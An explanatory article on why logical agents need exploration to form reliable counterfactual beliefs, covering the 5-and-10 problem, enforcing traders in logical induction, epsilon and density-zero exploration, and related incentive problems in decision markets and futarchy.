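# Exploration as a Source of Counterfactual Information in Logical Agents

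## Why an agent lacks information about the actions it does not take

Exploration means taking an action to find out what it leads to, even when another action looks better. Machine learning uses it to teach programs about unfamiliar environments. Researchers have also proposed it as one remedy for a problem with logical agents. A logical agent is a program that reasons about mathematical facts it has not yet worked out, including the outputs of its own code. Such an agent can come to predict what it will do, and it then has trouble judging the actions it might have taken instead. Researchers disagree about how much exploration an agent needs and how far the results can be trusted.

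In the ordinary picture of choice, an agent lists its available actions, estimates the expected utility of each (utility is a number for how good an outcome is), and takes the action with the highest estimate. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask what it means for a deterministic program in a deterministic world to make these estimates. The program will take exactly one action, so to evaluate any other, it needs a description of a world in which it does something that it does not in fact do. Philosophers call reasoning about such a world counterfactual reasoning, and Soares and Fallenstein wrote that no satisfactory theory of it existed at the time.

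### Dividing by zero

Probability theory offers an obvious candidate. The probability of B given A is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of A:

P(B | A) = P(B and A) / P(A)

If someone takes the train on 20 days out of 100 and arrives late on 5 of those 20, the probability of lateness given the train is 0.05 / 0.20, or one quarter. The same ratio formula yields a conditional expectation, the utility an agent expects given that it takes action a. Each possible utility u counts in proportion to its conditional probability:

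E(U | A = a) = sum over u of u × P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a)

Under evidential decision theory, an agent should take the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. Under causal decision theory, the agent should consider only what each action would cause, holding fixed everything the action does not influence.

Both formulas above require a denominator greater than zero. If an agent is certain that it will not take the action, P(A = a) is 0, and so is the probability of the action together with any outcome. Both formulas then give 0/0, which is undefined, so they provide no reason to prefer one estimate of the action's value to another.

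Causal decision theory does not require dividing by the probability of an action. In its usual formal version, the agent takes a graph of causes, cuts the arrows that lead into its own action, and sets the action directly. But someone has to supply a graph in which the action is a single node, and an accurate description of the machine contains only transistors. Soares and Fallenstein call the theory underspecified for this reason. The agents described below use conditional expectations instead.

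The ratio can mislead an agent even when it is defined. It is arguably defined for any real agent, since hardware can fail and every action therefore keeps some tiny probability. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost sure to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays struck its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it has been damaged and would pay a lot to have itself reset, so the best action looks bad. The agent needs to know what the action would bring about, but the ratio reflects what might have caused it.

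### The choice between 5 and 10 dollars

In the standard example, an agent that cares only about money and knows its own source code can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Suppose the code leads it to take the 5 and the agent has worked this out. It then assigns probability zero to taking the 10, so the ratio formula does not rule out the belief that the 10 would bring it nothing. If it holds that belief, it prefers the 5 and takes it, as it predicted.

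*Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. A person about to take the 10 may wonder what taking the 5 would mean and come up with something silly, such as having gone blind. An absurd belief about the bill not taken is often harmless, and this person still gets ten dollars. But a formal agent can get stuck taking the 5, with an equally silly belief about the 10. Demski and Garrabrant do not expect machines that deduce their own actions to be a big practical problem. The example interests them because the agent knows everything about the situation and still lacks a sound way to compare two sums of money.

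Standard probability theory gives probability 1 to every logical truth, so an ideal reasoner with its own source code would know its action at once. A real program has to spend time working out its action, but Demski and Garrabrant warn, in the version of the survey that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published online, that agents without the ideal reasoner's logical omniscience may run into the same problem. Explaining how this could happen requires a theory of belief for a reasoner that has not finished its calculations.

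### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises those probabilities day by day. A sentence may state a famous conjecture, or that a certain program outputs 0 on a certain input. A slow deductive process runs alongside the algorithm and publishes theorems as it proves them. The algorithm should assign reasonable probabilities to sentences before this process settles them. For example, if the distant digits of pi are too hard to compute, it should learn to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular one of them is a 7.

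The paper treats such probabilities as prices in order to say when they are reasonable. Each sentence is a share worth one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 75% means that the share trades at 75 cents. A market state is the full list of prices on a given day. A trader is a program that places bets based on the date and the history of prices. A trader is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the day number.

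Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share each day. The trader's possible losses grow only until the deductive process publishes the theorem. After that, every share pays a dollar, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever. A trader exploits the market when its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*).

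Among other things, this condition implies that if a fast program can write out an endless list of theorems, a logical inductor learns to give the nth theorem a probability close to 1 by day n, however long its proof takes to arrive. The algorithm achieves such results by pooling the orders of more and more traders, keeping each within a budget, and looking for prices at which the pooled orders roughly cancel. Traders that lose have less to bet with afterwards, so prices move towards the estimates of those that win.

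The condition also constrains only the long run, so a market whose prices are nonsense on day 23 can still be a logical inductor. It does not specify how much wealth each trader starts with. Garrabrant and colleagues define conditional probabilities by the ratio formula, except that every sentence has probability 1 conditional on a sentence of probability zero. They chose this convention to simplify their proofs and tell readers that they may ignore it. It does not help an agent evaluate an action of probability zero, because "the 10 brings ten dollars" and "the 10 brings nothing" both get probability 1.

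### The enforcing trader

A logical inductor only forms beliefs, so an agent needs a further rule that turns them into actions. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, takes the simplest rule available and applies it to the two bills. On each day n the agent's action A_n is either 5 or 10. Its utility U_n is A_n / 10, so the 5 is worth 0.5 and the 10 is worth 1. The code compares two conditional expectations taken from that day's market state:

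- if E(U_n | A_n = 5) is greater than E(U_n | A_n = 10), output 5;
- otherwise, output 10.

Garrabrant argues that no one can prove this agent ends up taking the 10, because there is a logical inductor with which it ends up taking the 5.

His construction relies on conditional bets. The buyer of a conditional bet pays a price p and gets it back if the condition is false. If the condition is true, the bet is settled like an ordinary bet. A trader can build a bet on X given C from ordinary shares by buying one share of "X and C" and p shares of "not C", which together pay exactly p if C is false.

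Suppose the market also contains a trader that starts with most of the wealth. *Passing Troll Bridge*, a later post on a related decision problem, calls this kind of strategy an enforcing trader. A day in this market goes as follows.

1. The enforcing trader spends its wealth on conditional bets that hold the expectation given the 5 at about 0.5 and the expectation given the 10 at about 0. No other trader has the money to move these prices far.
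2. The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the 5.
3. The utility is 0.5, as the first group of bets predicted, so the enforcing trader loses nothing on them.
4. The condition of the second group, that the agent takes the 10, is false. Those bets are void and the stakes go back.
5. The enforcing trader begins the next day as rich as before and does the same again.

Suppose the enforcing trader sells, for 1 cent, a contract that pays a dollar if the utility is 1, on condition that the agent takes the 10. The contract is really worth a dollar, so the seller would lose 99 cents on each one if the agent took the 10. But the agent never does, so a rival trader that buys these contracts gets its money back every time and makes no profit. This kind of market corrects its mistakes by moving money from traders that bet badly to traders that bet well, and here no trader gains or loses money. Nobody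 exploits the market either, so a logical inductor can go on holding a false conditional belief.

The argument assumes that the deductive process establishes each day's action and utility before the next day's bets. If it is slower, the same method works if bets are placed only on days far enough apart for each round to settle before the next begins.

*What would I do* (Garrabrant, 2020), a short talk on programs that predict themselves, gives a second case. Going left always wins and going right wins half the time. Depending on its inductor, an agent may still go right forever, because the inductor puts the chance of winning on the left near zero and the agent never goes left to test this. In the discussion after the talk, David Manheim compared the agent to a robot in Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* that will not cross an empty street because it has never crossed one and so does not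 know whether it would be hit.

This failure needs a hand-picked trader with most of the money, so it is unclear how worrying it is. Replying to comments on Garrabrant's post, Sam Eisenstat said that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers use something like a worst case instead. He expected problems found this way to correspond to real ones in superintelligent agents, though he acknowledged that the question is difficult.

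He also conceded that the two-bill example is easier than the problem it stands for. Anyone can prove that taking the 10 gives a utility of 1, so an inductor that respects elementary logic and gives probability 1 to anything with a proof will handle the case correctly. According to *Passing Troll Bridge*, even the original algorithm has a loophole with the same effect. Its budgets do not limit purchases of a sentence that already has a proof, since such a purchase cannot lose money. If a proof that the 10 pays ten dollars appears in time, a small trader can buy enough shares to overwhelm the enforcing trader. The post therefore holds that Garrabrant's argument, as it stands, is invalid for the original algorithm. However, it also states a strong suspicion that a suitable ordering of proofs could drive any given inductor to either bill, and it describes a variant of the algorithm that caps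 the number of shares a trader can move, in which enforcing traders keep their power.

The construction therefore matters most when the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from experience. Eisenstat explained that these cases motivated the work. They are also the cases in which an agent most needs experience of the action it is avoiding.

### Why more computing time does not help

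More computation eventually corrects a mistaken belief about an ordinary sentence, because the deductive process reaches the sentence, the bets settle, and whoever was wrong pays. For a belief about what happens if the agent takes the 10, more computation instead reveals that the agent takes the 5, which makes the condition false and returns the stakes. "If the agent takes the 10, its utility is 0" and "if the agent takes the 10, its utility is 1" are then both true as statements of logic, because an implication whose first half is false is true whatever its second half is. As the agent grows surer of its own action, the probability of the alternative falls further towards zero, and the ratio formula divides by an ever smaller number.

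Agents that choose by searching for proofs face a related problem. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) describes the usual answer, a rule under which the agent immediately takes any action that it proves it will not take.

A commenter on Garrabrant's post suggested making the market doubt the agent's choice by adding wealthy traders that would keep the probability of every action above some small minimum whenever the agent has a decision to make. Eisenstat did not see how this would work. A conditional bet is refunded whenever the agent does not take the action, regardless of the probability the market gave that action beforehand. The enforcing trader can therefore lose money only if the agent takes the 10 on some days. Unless the bets are changed to remove the refund, this requires a rule that makes the agent sometimes take the 10, whatever it expects to get.

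## The case for exploring at a fixed rate

Forced exploration makes an agent take each action some of the time, whatever outcome it expects. Its supporters hold that an agent's beliefs about an action become reliable only if it sometimes takes that action. In the 2020 talk on programs that predict themselves, Garrabrant warned that an agent that never explores can miss many opportunities.

The simplest remedy of this kind is epsilon-exploration, which gives every action at least a small fixed probability ε. Garrabrant discussed it in 2017 as an attempted fix for the two-bill problem. By October of that year it was routine, and the post *Predictable Exploration* adopted it "as usual, to make the counterfactuals well-behaved".

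### The algorithm

Garrabrant's talk presents the rule through a game in which the agent goes left or right on each day n and then wins or loses. A_n is the action and W_n is the sentence "the agent wins on day n". If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, the conditional expectation of an action is simply the probability of winning given that action. The agent reads its probabilities from that day's market state, P_n, and works through four lines:

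1. If P_n(A_n = left) < ε, go left.
2. Otherwise, if P_n(A_n = right) < ε, go right.
3. Otherwise, if P_n(W_n | A_n = left) > P_n(W_n | A_n = right), go left.
4. Otherwise, go right.

Suppose the exploration rate ε is 0.1. If the market gives less than a 10% probability to the agent going left, the agent goes left. The same rule applies to going right. The agent compares its chances of winning with each action only when both actions have a probability of at least 10%.

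This order of steps ensures that an action's probability is at least ε when the agent divides by it, so the ratio formula never yields 0/0. The first two lines also make the agent actually take each action on some days, which costs an enforcing trader money.

Garrabrant compares epsilon-exploration to the rule that a proof-searching agent takes any action it proves it will not take. If the agent's axioms are consistent, it never finds such a proof, because it would then take the action and the axioms would have proved something false. The agent therefore never has to use the rule, as a commenter pointed out under *Musings on Exploration*, a 2018 post that argues against exploration rules. An agent with epsilon-exploration, however, does take the action it expected to avoid, and continues to do so.

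### Randomness from self-prediction

The four-line agent is a deterministic program, and it is unpredictable because it acts against its own forecast. Garrabrant's talk begins with a program that does only this. It goes left if P_n(A_n = left), the market's probability that it will go left, is below one half, and otherwise goes right. The forecast ends up at one half, or at p if the threshold is p instead.

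Garrabrant proves such results by assuming that the forecast does not converge as claimed, then asking how someone who can see the market's prices could make money from the failure to converge. With a threshold of 0.1, for example, the program goes left whenever a share in "left" costs less than 10 cents.

- Suppose the price is below 9 cents on infinitely many days. The program goes left on all of them, so each share pays a dollar. A trader that buys one share at a time, waiting for each bet to settle, gains at least 91 cents per share forever.
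- Suppose the price is above 11 cents on infinitely many days. The program goes right on all of them, so the shares are worthless. A trader that sells one at a time keeps at least 11 cents per share forever.

No efficient trader can exploit a logical inductor, so neither situation is possible. The same argument works for any margin smaller than one cent, so the price converges to 10 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues had proved a general form of this result for what they call paradoxical sentences, each of which is true exactly when the market gives it a probability below p on a certain day. In their analogy, a friend with a brain scanner that can read your beliefs asks how likely it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. The claim becomes false if you grow confident in it and true if you grow doubtful. This pushes your belief so close to 80% that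 you cannot tell whether the scanner will find it above or below that value.

No price is correct, because the share is worth a dollar at any price below 10 cents and nothing at 10 cents or more. A trader that could switch from buying to selling exactly at the threshold would profit every day, but by definition the amounts a trader buys or sells must vary continuously with the price. Each trader therefore has some price at which it stops buying, and the market settles so near the threshold that no trader can exploit the difference.

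The price is a forecast, so the argument must also show that the program goes left as often as the price suggests. Another theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues shows that the average gap between forecasts and outcomes keeps returning to zero, and that if it converges, it converges to zero. So if the share of days on which the program goes left converges, it must converge to p. But it may not converge. Garrabrant acknowledged, in reply to a question about the talk, that the program might go left for many days in a row while still being unpredictable. The share does converge if we count only days spaced far enough apart for a program to work out each outcome before the next forecast is due.

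The result about returning to p also holds on any infinite set of days that is easy to compute, such as the even-numbered ones. The program cannot go left only on odd-numbered days, because traders would notice and drive the even-day price below the threshold, and the program would then go left on an even-numbered day. Someone with enough computing power could run the code and know every action in advance, but to the traders the program behaves much like a biased coin, since none of them can reliably profit from its choices.

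### Left always wins, right wins half the time

In this game, an agent that doesn't explore may go right forever. Suppose an enforcing trader keeps the agent going right by holding the estimated chance of winning on the left near zero, and the agent then starts exploring at a rate of 0.1.

1. The comparison favours right, at 0.5 against roughly 0, so the agent goes right whenever it is not exploring.
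2. The market comes to expect this, and the price of "left" falls. As soon as it drops below 10 cents, the agent goes left. The agent now behaves like the program above, with a forecast near 10% and a left turn on roughly one day in ten.
3. Every left turn wins. The enforcing trader's condition has come true, so it now loses 99 cents on every one-dollar contract that it sold for 1 cent.
4. The buyers of those contracts turn each cent into a dollar and have more to bet with the next time.
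5. The enforcing trader can no longer hold the price down. Once the estimated chance of winning on the left passes one half, the agent starts to go left by deliberate choice.

The enforcing trader can postpone this by risking less. If it stakes half its wealth each day, ten left turns leave it with less than a thousandth of what it had, and at this exploration rate ten left turns take about a hundred days. Smaller stakes make the money last longer but affect prices less. The trader can't avoid betting on exploration days, because it can't reliably tell which days those are.

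The same conclusion follows without tracking anyone's wealth. For each day n, the sentence "the agent does not both go left and lose on day n" is true, and running the game confirms it. A fast program can list these theorems, so the market's probability for "left and loses" on day n must shrink to zero, even before the day's result is known. This helps little if the agent never explores, because the probability of "left" also shrinks to zero. If both probabilities are 0.001, the ratio formula gives a 100% chance of losing on the left. If the agent explores at a rate of 0.1, the probability of "left" is at least 0.1 whenever the agent makes the comparison. The ratio is then at most 0.001 / 0.1, or 1%, and it keeps falling as the numerator falls.

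The calculation also shows that a very low exploration rate magnifies errors. Dividing by a probability of 0.1 multiplies an error in the numerator by 10, and dividing by 0.0001 multiplies it by 10,000. *Musings on Exploration* makes this point with a theorem that, even for the best estimates available to a reasoner with limited computing time, estimates conditional on an unlikely event are worse than estimates conditional on a likely one. An agent with a small ε has to wait until its other estimates are very accurate before it can trust its beliefs about the action it rarely takes.

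Once the agent prefers left, exploration works in the other direction. The price of "right" falls to ε, and the agent goes right with probability ε. It goes left with probability 1 − ε and wins all of those games, and it wins half of the rest:

P(win) = (1 − ε) × 1 + ε × 1/2 = 1 − ε/2

The agent wins 95% of the time at ε = 0.1 and 99.5% at ε = 0.01, while an agent stuck on the right wins 50%. In general, the long-run loss per decision is ε times the gap between each inferior action and the best one. This loss is small when the gap is half a point, but it can be very large when an action does irreversible harm.

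The two bills give the same numbers, since the 10 is worth 1 and the 5 is worth 0.5. Garrabrant states that the exploring agent converges to taking the 10 on all but a share ε of days. A more careful version in parentheses, which allows for the long runs described above, is that the "lower density" of taking the 5 is at most ε. That is, the running share of days on which the agent takes the 5 keeps returning to about ε or less, though it may rise higher in between.

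The talk also describes a variant that keeps the exploration lines and replaces the comparison. The agent asks what it probably did, given that it won, and copies that distribution. If it goes left with probability q, then given a win it went left with probability

q / (q + (1 − q)/2) = 2q / (1 + q)

Starting from q = 0.5, repeated copying gives 0.67, 0.8, 0.89, and so on towards 1. The variant changes gradually while the original rule switches suddenly, but Garrabrant found that both reach the same result. The variant needs exploration just as much, because an agent that starts with q = 0 gets 0 back from the formula and would never discover the left.

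None of these results gives a useful limit on how long learning takes. Daniel Filan asked after the talk whether the variant learns more slowly, and Garrabrant guessed that the difference would not be meaningful, apart from the extra time the inductor needs to form good beliefs about a more complicated program. Garrabrant and colleagues say they have only poor bounds on how long their inductor takes to converge. An agent that explores on 10% of days will eventually learn that left always wins, but the theory does not guarantee that it will do so by day 100 or day 1,000,000.

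### Learning from simpler versions of itself

The examples so far repeat the same choice on endless days, but an agent may face an important decision only once. Exploration can still inform that decision because a "day" in logical induction measures how much computation the inductor has done, and no physical time has to pass between days. The agent of day n is a program with the number n written into it. The agents of earlier days are nearly the same program with smaller numbers, and they read market states that took less work to compute. By day n, the deductive process has run many of these earlier programs and published their actions and payoffs.

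Garrabrant says that when an agent considers an action it would not normally take, it has data on what happened when simpler versions of itself explored and took that action. A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* applied this to one-off decisions, arguing that an agent learns mostly from exploration by similar but simpler agents and little from its own. If your brain has size 10^1000, you can simulate agents with brains of size 10^999 choosing between the same two bills. Some of them will explore and take the 10, and you learn from them how the choice of bill relates to the money received.

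By this argument, an agent can have well-tested beliefs about a decision the first time it faces it for real, provided the smaller problems resemble the real one in the relevant way. This is easy to arrange for the two bills, because the code that pays out 10 dollars is the same whatever the size of the agent. It is harder when the result depends on facts about the physical world. A simulated agent can show whether a street is safe to cross only if the simulator already has an accurate model of the traffic.

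The argument also does not reduce the agent's own exploration. The commenter accepted that each agent has some chance of exploring in a way it cannot recover from, but found it reassuring that only a few agents in the whole series would do so. The post's author replied that exploration never stops in the standard formulation. Learning from other agents can save an agent time, but an agent facing the one-off decision still takes the inferior action with probability ε, even when the simulations have already shown that it is inferior.

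### The robot at the empty street

The robot in Gary Drescher's *Good and Real* never crosses an empty street. David Manheim drew a comparison with this robot and concluded that it needs some finite probability of crossing before it can work out whether it should, which supports the case for exploration. Epsilon-exploration provides that probability. The robot crosses the empty street on a small share of occasions, arrives unharmed, and revises its estimate.

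Drescher has also described an agent that needs no such experiments. In the talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (Drescher, 2009), a deterministic agent in a simulated world stands with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. It correctly works out that it would fall if it stepped towards the cliff, so it takes the fruit and never steps that way. But the example assumes that the agent can tell what would happen. Drescher acknowledged that a full argument would need a convincing theory of what "would be" the case "if" the agent acted differently, and that the talk did not supply one.

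Epsilon-exploration lets an agent collect evidence without waiting for that theory. But the rule that gets the robot across the street also sends the other agent over the cliff on a fraction ε of its visits. A reader of Garrabrant's talk pointed out that people avoid most such experiments because they assume the world follows simple rules, which lets them extend what they know to actions they have never tried. The reader added that an agent unable to rely on such rules has to accept some failures to learn.

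Ben Pace asked Garrabrant if it wasn't awful that the agent could have accurate beliefs only by adding a strange special case that it would merely pretend to act on. Garrabrant agreed that it was "pretty awful" but rejected the word "pretend", since the agent really does take the exploratory actions with probability ε. In reply to Stuart Armstrong, Garrabrant called exploration the best thing available at the time against spurious counterfactuals, the false beliefs about untaken actions that keep an agent from taking them. Garrabrant said that exploration stops an agent from being locked out of a better option, but that it has weaknesses. The most obvious one, which Garrabrant had named in 2017, is that an agent that makes many different decisions and takes a bad action in a fixed share of them could cause a disaster.

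## How rare exploration can become

An agent that explores at a fixed rate keeps taking the inferior action long after it has learned which action is better. Garrabrant proposed density-zero exploration, in which the agent never stops exploring, but the share of days on which it explores (the density) shrinks to zero.

### Two demands on the rate

The falling rate has to satisfy two demands that pull against each other:

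- The agent must explore enough in total to ruin every enforcing trader. A rich one can survive any finite number of explorations.
- The rate must fall to zero, so that the average loss per decision does too. If no action does lasting harm, the agent then behaves optimally in the limit.

The expected number of explorations is the sum of the daily exploration rates. If the rate on day n is 2^-n, the agent explores with probability 1/2 on day 1, 1/4 on day 2, 1/8 on day 3, and so on. These probabilities add up to 1, so the agent is expected to explore only once ever, which doesn't meet the first demand. With a constant rate of 0.1, the expected number reaches 100 by day 1,000 and keeps growing without limit, but the agent never gets closer to acting optimally.

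An exploration rate of 1/n on day n seems to meet both demands. The rate falls to zero, but the expected number of explorations, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., grows without limit. This total grows slowly, reaching about 7.5 by day 1,000 and 14.4 by day 1,000,000. Ten explorations nearly ruin an enforcing trader that stakes half its wealth each day. Such a trader lasts about 12,400 days at this rate, compared with about 100 at a constant rate of 0.1.

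### Days that are powers of two

An enforcing trader does not have to bet every day. Suppose it bets only on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. At a rate of 1/n, the expected number of explorations on those days is

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 2

The trader can expect to lose twice. If it survives those losses, it can steer the agent away from the good action on later powers of two. It never bets on other days, so evidence from them does not ruin it. Powers of two are a tiny share of all days, but the most important decisions could fall on them.

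Other rates that are easy to compute fail in the same way. A trader that can compute the rate waits for a day when it is below 1/2, then one when it is below 1/4, then 1/8, and so on, and bets only on those days.

The problem is worse for an agent that gets its randomness from predicting itself, because it explores only when the price of the neglected action falls below the exploration rate. On sufficiently sparse days, a second wealthy trader can buy enough shares in "left" to keep the price just above that rate, so the agent never explores on those days. The shares turn out to be worthless, but they are so cheap that the trader's total loss stays bounded.

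### A rate for every set of days

Garrabrant's repair makes the agent explore infinitely often on every infinite set of days that a trader could single out. Only efficient traders take part in the market, so it is enough to cover the sets that an efficient program can compute. The repair gives each such set X a positive weight p(X), with all the weights adding up to 1. The exploration rate on day n is

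rate(n) = sum over X of p(X) × X_n

where X_n is 1/k if day n is the k-th member of X, and 0 if day n is not in X. The agent therefore explores with probability at least p(X)/k on the k-th member of X.

Suppose the powers of two have a weight of 0.1. Day 1,048,576 is the 21st power of two, counting day 1, so the agent explores that day with probability at least 0.1/21, or about 0.5%. Under the 1/n rule, the probability would be about one in a million.

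The repaired rate meets both demands:

- On any set X, the expected number of explorations is at least p(X) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...). This has no upper limit, however small p(X) is.
- To see that the rate eventually drops below 1%, pick finitely many sets that together hold more than 99.5% of the weight. Their 1/k terms all shrink, so after some day these sets contribute less than 0.5% in total. The remaining sets hold less than 0.5% of the weight and can't contribute more than that, because 1/k is never greater than 1. The same reasoning works for any threshold above zero.

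No efficient trader can compute this rate, because if one could, it would again bet only on the days when the rate is lowest. The agent therefore needs more computing time than the traders have.

The guarantee also concerns only the very long run. With a weight of 0.1, the powers of two contribute one expected exploration of their own only after 12,367 of them have passed, when the day number has more than 3,700 digits.

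### Slow feedback

These sums assume that the agent explores at random with a known probability. A self-predicting agent does not explore at random, so its designers must also prove that it explores infinitely often.

The obvious proof assumes that the agent explores only finitely often on some set of days, and that the market prices the sentence "the agent explores" at about 1/k dollars on the k-th of those days. A trader that sells one share on each of those days collects 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... dollars, which grows without bound, and pays out only finitely often. This trader would exploit the market, which is impossible.

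This argument can fail if the market takes a long time to settle whether the agent explored. A trader that keeps selling before then builds up unsettled shares, each of which might cost it a dollar. Its possible losses have no limit, so it does not count as exploiting the market. A trader that waits for each result before selling again misses most of the sales. If it sells only on the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th members of the set, and so on, it collects at most 2 dollars in total. Waiting is not a problem at a fixed exploration rate of 0.1, because every sale brings in about 10 cents.

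The researcher who raised this difficulty still strongly expected the agent to explore infinitely often, and later judged the problem minor. It disappears if traders can compute a limit on how long each result will take. They can then choose a sparser subset of the days, B, so that each result arrives before the next bet. Garrabrant and colleagues had already analysed this situation. Garrabrant's repair gives B its own weight, so the proof works on B. Since B is part of the original set, the agent explores infinitely often on the original set too.

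### What rarity costs in accuracy

Exploring less also makes the agent's beliefs less accurate, because the ratio formula divides any error in the joint estimate (here, the probability that the agent goes left and loses) by the probability of going left. An error of 0.001 becomes 0.1 if the probability of going left is 0.01, and 1 if it is 0.001. An error of 1 is large enough to mistake a certain win for a certain loss.

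At a fixed exploration rate, the agent can wait for the error to shrink, but at a falling rate the divisor shrinks too. At a rate of 1/n, the factor in the theorem that *Musings on Exploration* cites is n, so an error in the joint estimate that shrinks like 1/√n becomes an error of √n in the conditional estimate, making that estimate useless. At a fixed rate it was enough to show that the probability of "left and loses" goes to zero, but now the joint estimate has to improve faster than exploration declines. The case for density-zero exploration depends on ruining the enforcing traders.

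If an action's payoff varies by chance, the agent also needs many trials to estimate it. With an exploration rate of 1/n, the agent gets about 14 trials in a million days, and its estimate of a win rate near one half is then typically off by about 13 percentage points. With a fixed rate of 1%, it gets 10,000 trials in the same time, and the typical error is half a percentage point.

### Decision markets

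Designers of betting markets have met a similar problem with human forecasters. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which an organisation runs a separate market for each option where people bet on how well it would turn out. The organisation picks the option with the best forecast and refunds the bets on the others. The same kind of refund lets an enforcing trader survive.

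Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) show how this can reward lying in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*. A company is choosing between solar and wind power. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last expert to report agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays experts for how much they improve the forecast for the option it chooses, using a standard measure of accuracy called the quadratic score.

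If the expert is honest, the company chooses wind, where the expert improved nothing, and pays the expert zero. If the expert claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the expert can expect to earn 2/9. The expert therefore expects to earn more by lying, and the company ends up with the worse option.

For an expert who considers one report at a time, a payment rule can make honesty the single best strategy if and only if every option has a positive probability of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. Chen, Kash and colleagues had already proved this in 2011, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*. To see why the condition is necessary, suppose the company is certain to reject one option and two experts disagree only about that option. Any given report earns both experts the same expected payment, so the same report is best for both, even though their honest reports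 differ.

When every option does have a positive probability, the company can make honesty pay by dividing each payment by the probability of the option it took. An option that it takes 1% of the time then pays 100 times as much, and the two factors cancel:

0.01 × (score / 0.01) = score

The expert can therefore expect to earn as much as if the company tested every option. Suppose the energy company picks the worse-looking option 1% of the time. An honest expert expects to earn 2/9 (about 0.22) for correcting the solar forecast, even though the company will probably choose wind. An expert who lies about wind still expects to earn 0.22 from solar but to lose 0.32 on the false wind forecast, for a net loss of about 0.10.

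The 2014 paper compares the company to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare equally for every question only if the assistant might grade any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be graded.

The rarer an option, the larger the payment when the company takes it. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* proves that the company's worst-case loss has no limit if some option's probability can get arbitrarily close to zero. The company's budget therefore limits how rare an option can be. If the largest payment before scaling is $100 and the company can afford $10,000, no option can have a probability below 1%. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) adds that low probabilities make forecasters' rewards vary widely.

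These results support exploration, but in an easier setting than a logical agent's. The experts already have beliefs about every option, and the payment rule only has to get them to reveal those beliefs. With scaled payments, even an exploration rate of 2^-n would give them a reason to be honest. A logical inductor has to discover which traders are right by settling their bets, so an agent that uses one needs to explore infinitely many times.

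A decision maker can also get honest advice without randomising, but it learns less. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, study a firm that always follows its expert's recommendation. The firm can give the expert a strict incentive to name the best action and its expected utility, for example by selling the expert shares in the project at a range of prices. It can't do the same for other details of the forecast without distorting the recommendation. If the firm paid for accuracy in general, the expert would favour actions with predictable results, even those certain to turn out badly. The firm also gets no forecasts for actions the expert doesn't recommend.

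*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) avoids randomising by making two or more forecasters compete, so that one gains only what the others lose. None of them then benefits from steering the decision. Hudson avoids randomising partly because people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and because a machine-learning system needs enormous amounts of training data to learn from very rare events. But the main proof assumes that every forecaster already knows the true probabilities, and an agent that has never tried an action does not know them.

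Randomness can also come from what forecasters don't know. In the lending model of *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021), people report simultaneously without seeing each other's reports, so none of them can rule out any option in advance, even if the final decision follows a fixed rule. A self-predicting agent relies on a similar kind of ignorance. Its code is deterministic, but the traders cannot foresee what it will do.

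### The futarchy debate

Hanson calls government by decision markets futarchy. In 2025, the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the prices in such markets do not show what a decision would cause. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay a dollar per share if it lands heads, and refund bets on the other coin.

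Coin A is the better choice, but a share in B is worth more to a trader. If other people discover that B always lands heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it and the share pays a dollar. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price falls and the trader gets a refund. Dynomight proved that changing the payouts can't fix this as long as the market refunds all bets when the price ends below some cutoff.

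Bolton Bailey then ran an actual version of the coin market, and traders bid B well above A. Bailey revealed B's type a day before closing, and by the close the prices reflected the true chances. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepted that prices can be badly biased if new information arrives after traders set them but before the decision is made. He thought organisations could usually avoid this sequence, for example by letting insiders trade and by announcing decisions just before making them.

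Hanson also accepts random decisions as a solution. In *Decision Selection Bias*, the decision maker rolls two dice and, on a double one, flips a coin to decide whether to change the policy. Traders' prices conditional on the double one show the policy's effect, because the coin does not depend on hidden information. The chance of a double one is 1/36, so each choice has a 1/72 chance of being picked at random.

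*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that randomising only a few decisions either leaves most of the bias in market prices or makes the prices cheap to manipulate. If an organisation randomises 5% of its decisions and all bets stand, 95% of the misleading correlation between a policy's approval and hidden conditions remains. If only the bets on randomised decisions stand, prices can reflect a policy's causal effects, but a manipulator rarely has to pay for moving them.

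The post's example is a contractor that bids up the market forecast for its own work. Officials randomise 1% of decisions and otherwise follow the prices 80% of the time. The contractor's bets on itself count only 0.5% of the time, so it can risk up to about 160 times the contract's value and still expect a profit. An honest trader who bets against it also gets paid only 0.5% of the time and has money tied up throughout. Refunds let the contractor survive, much as they do an enforcing trader.

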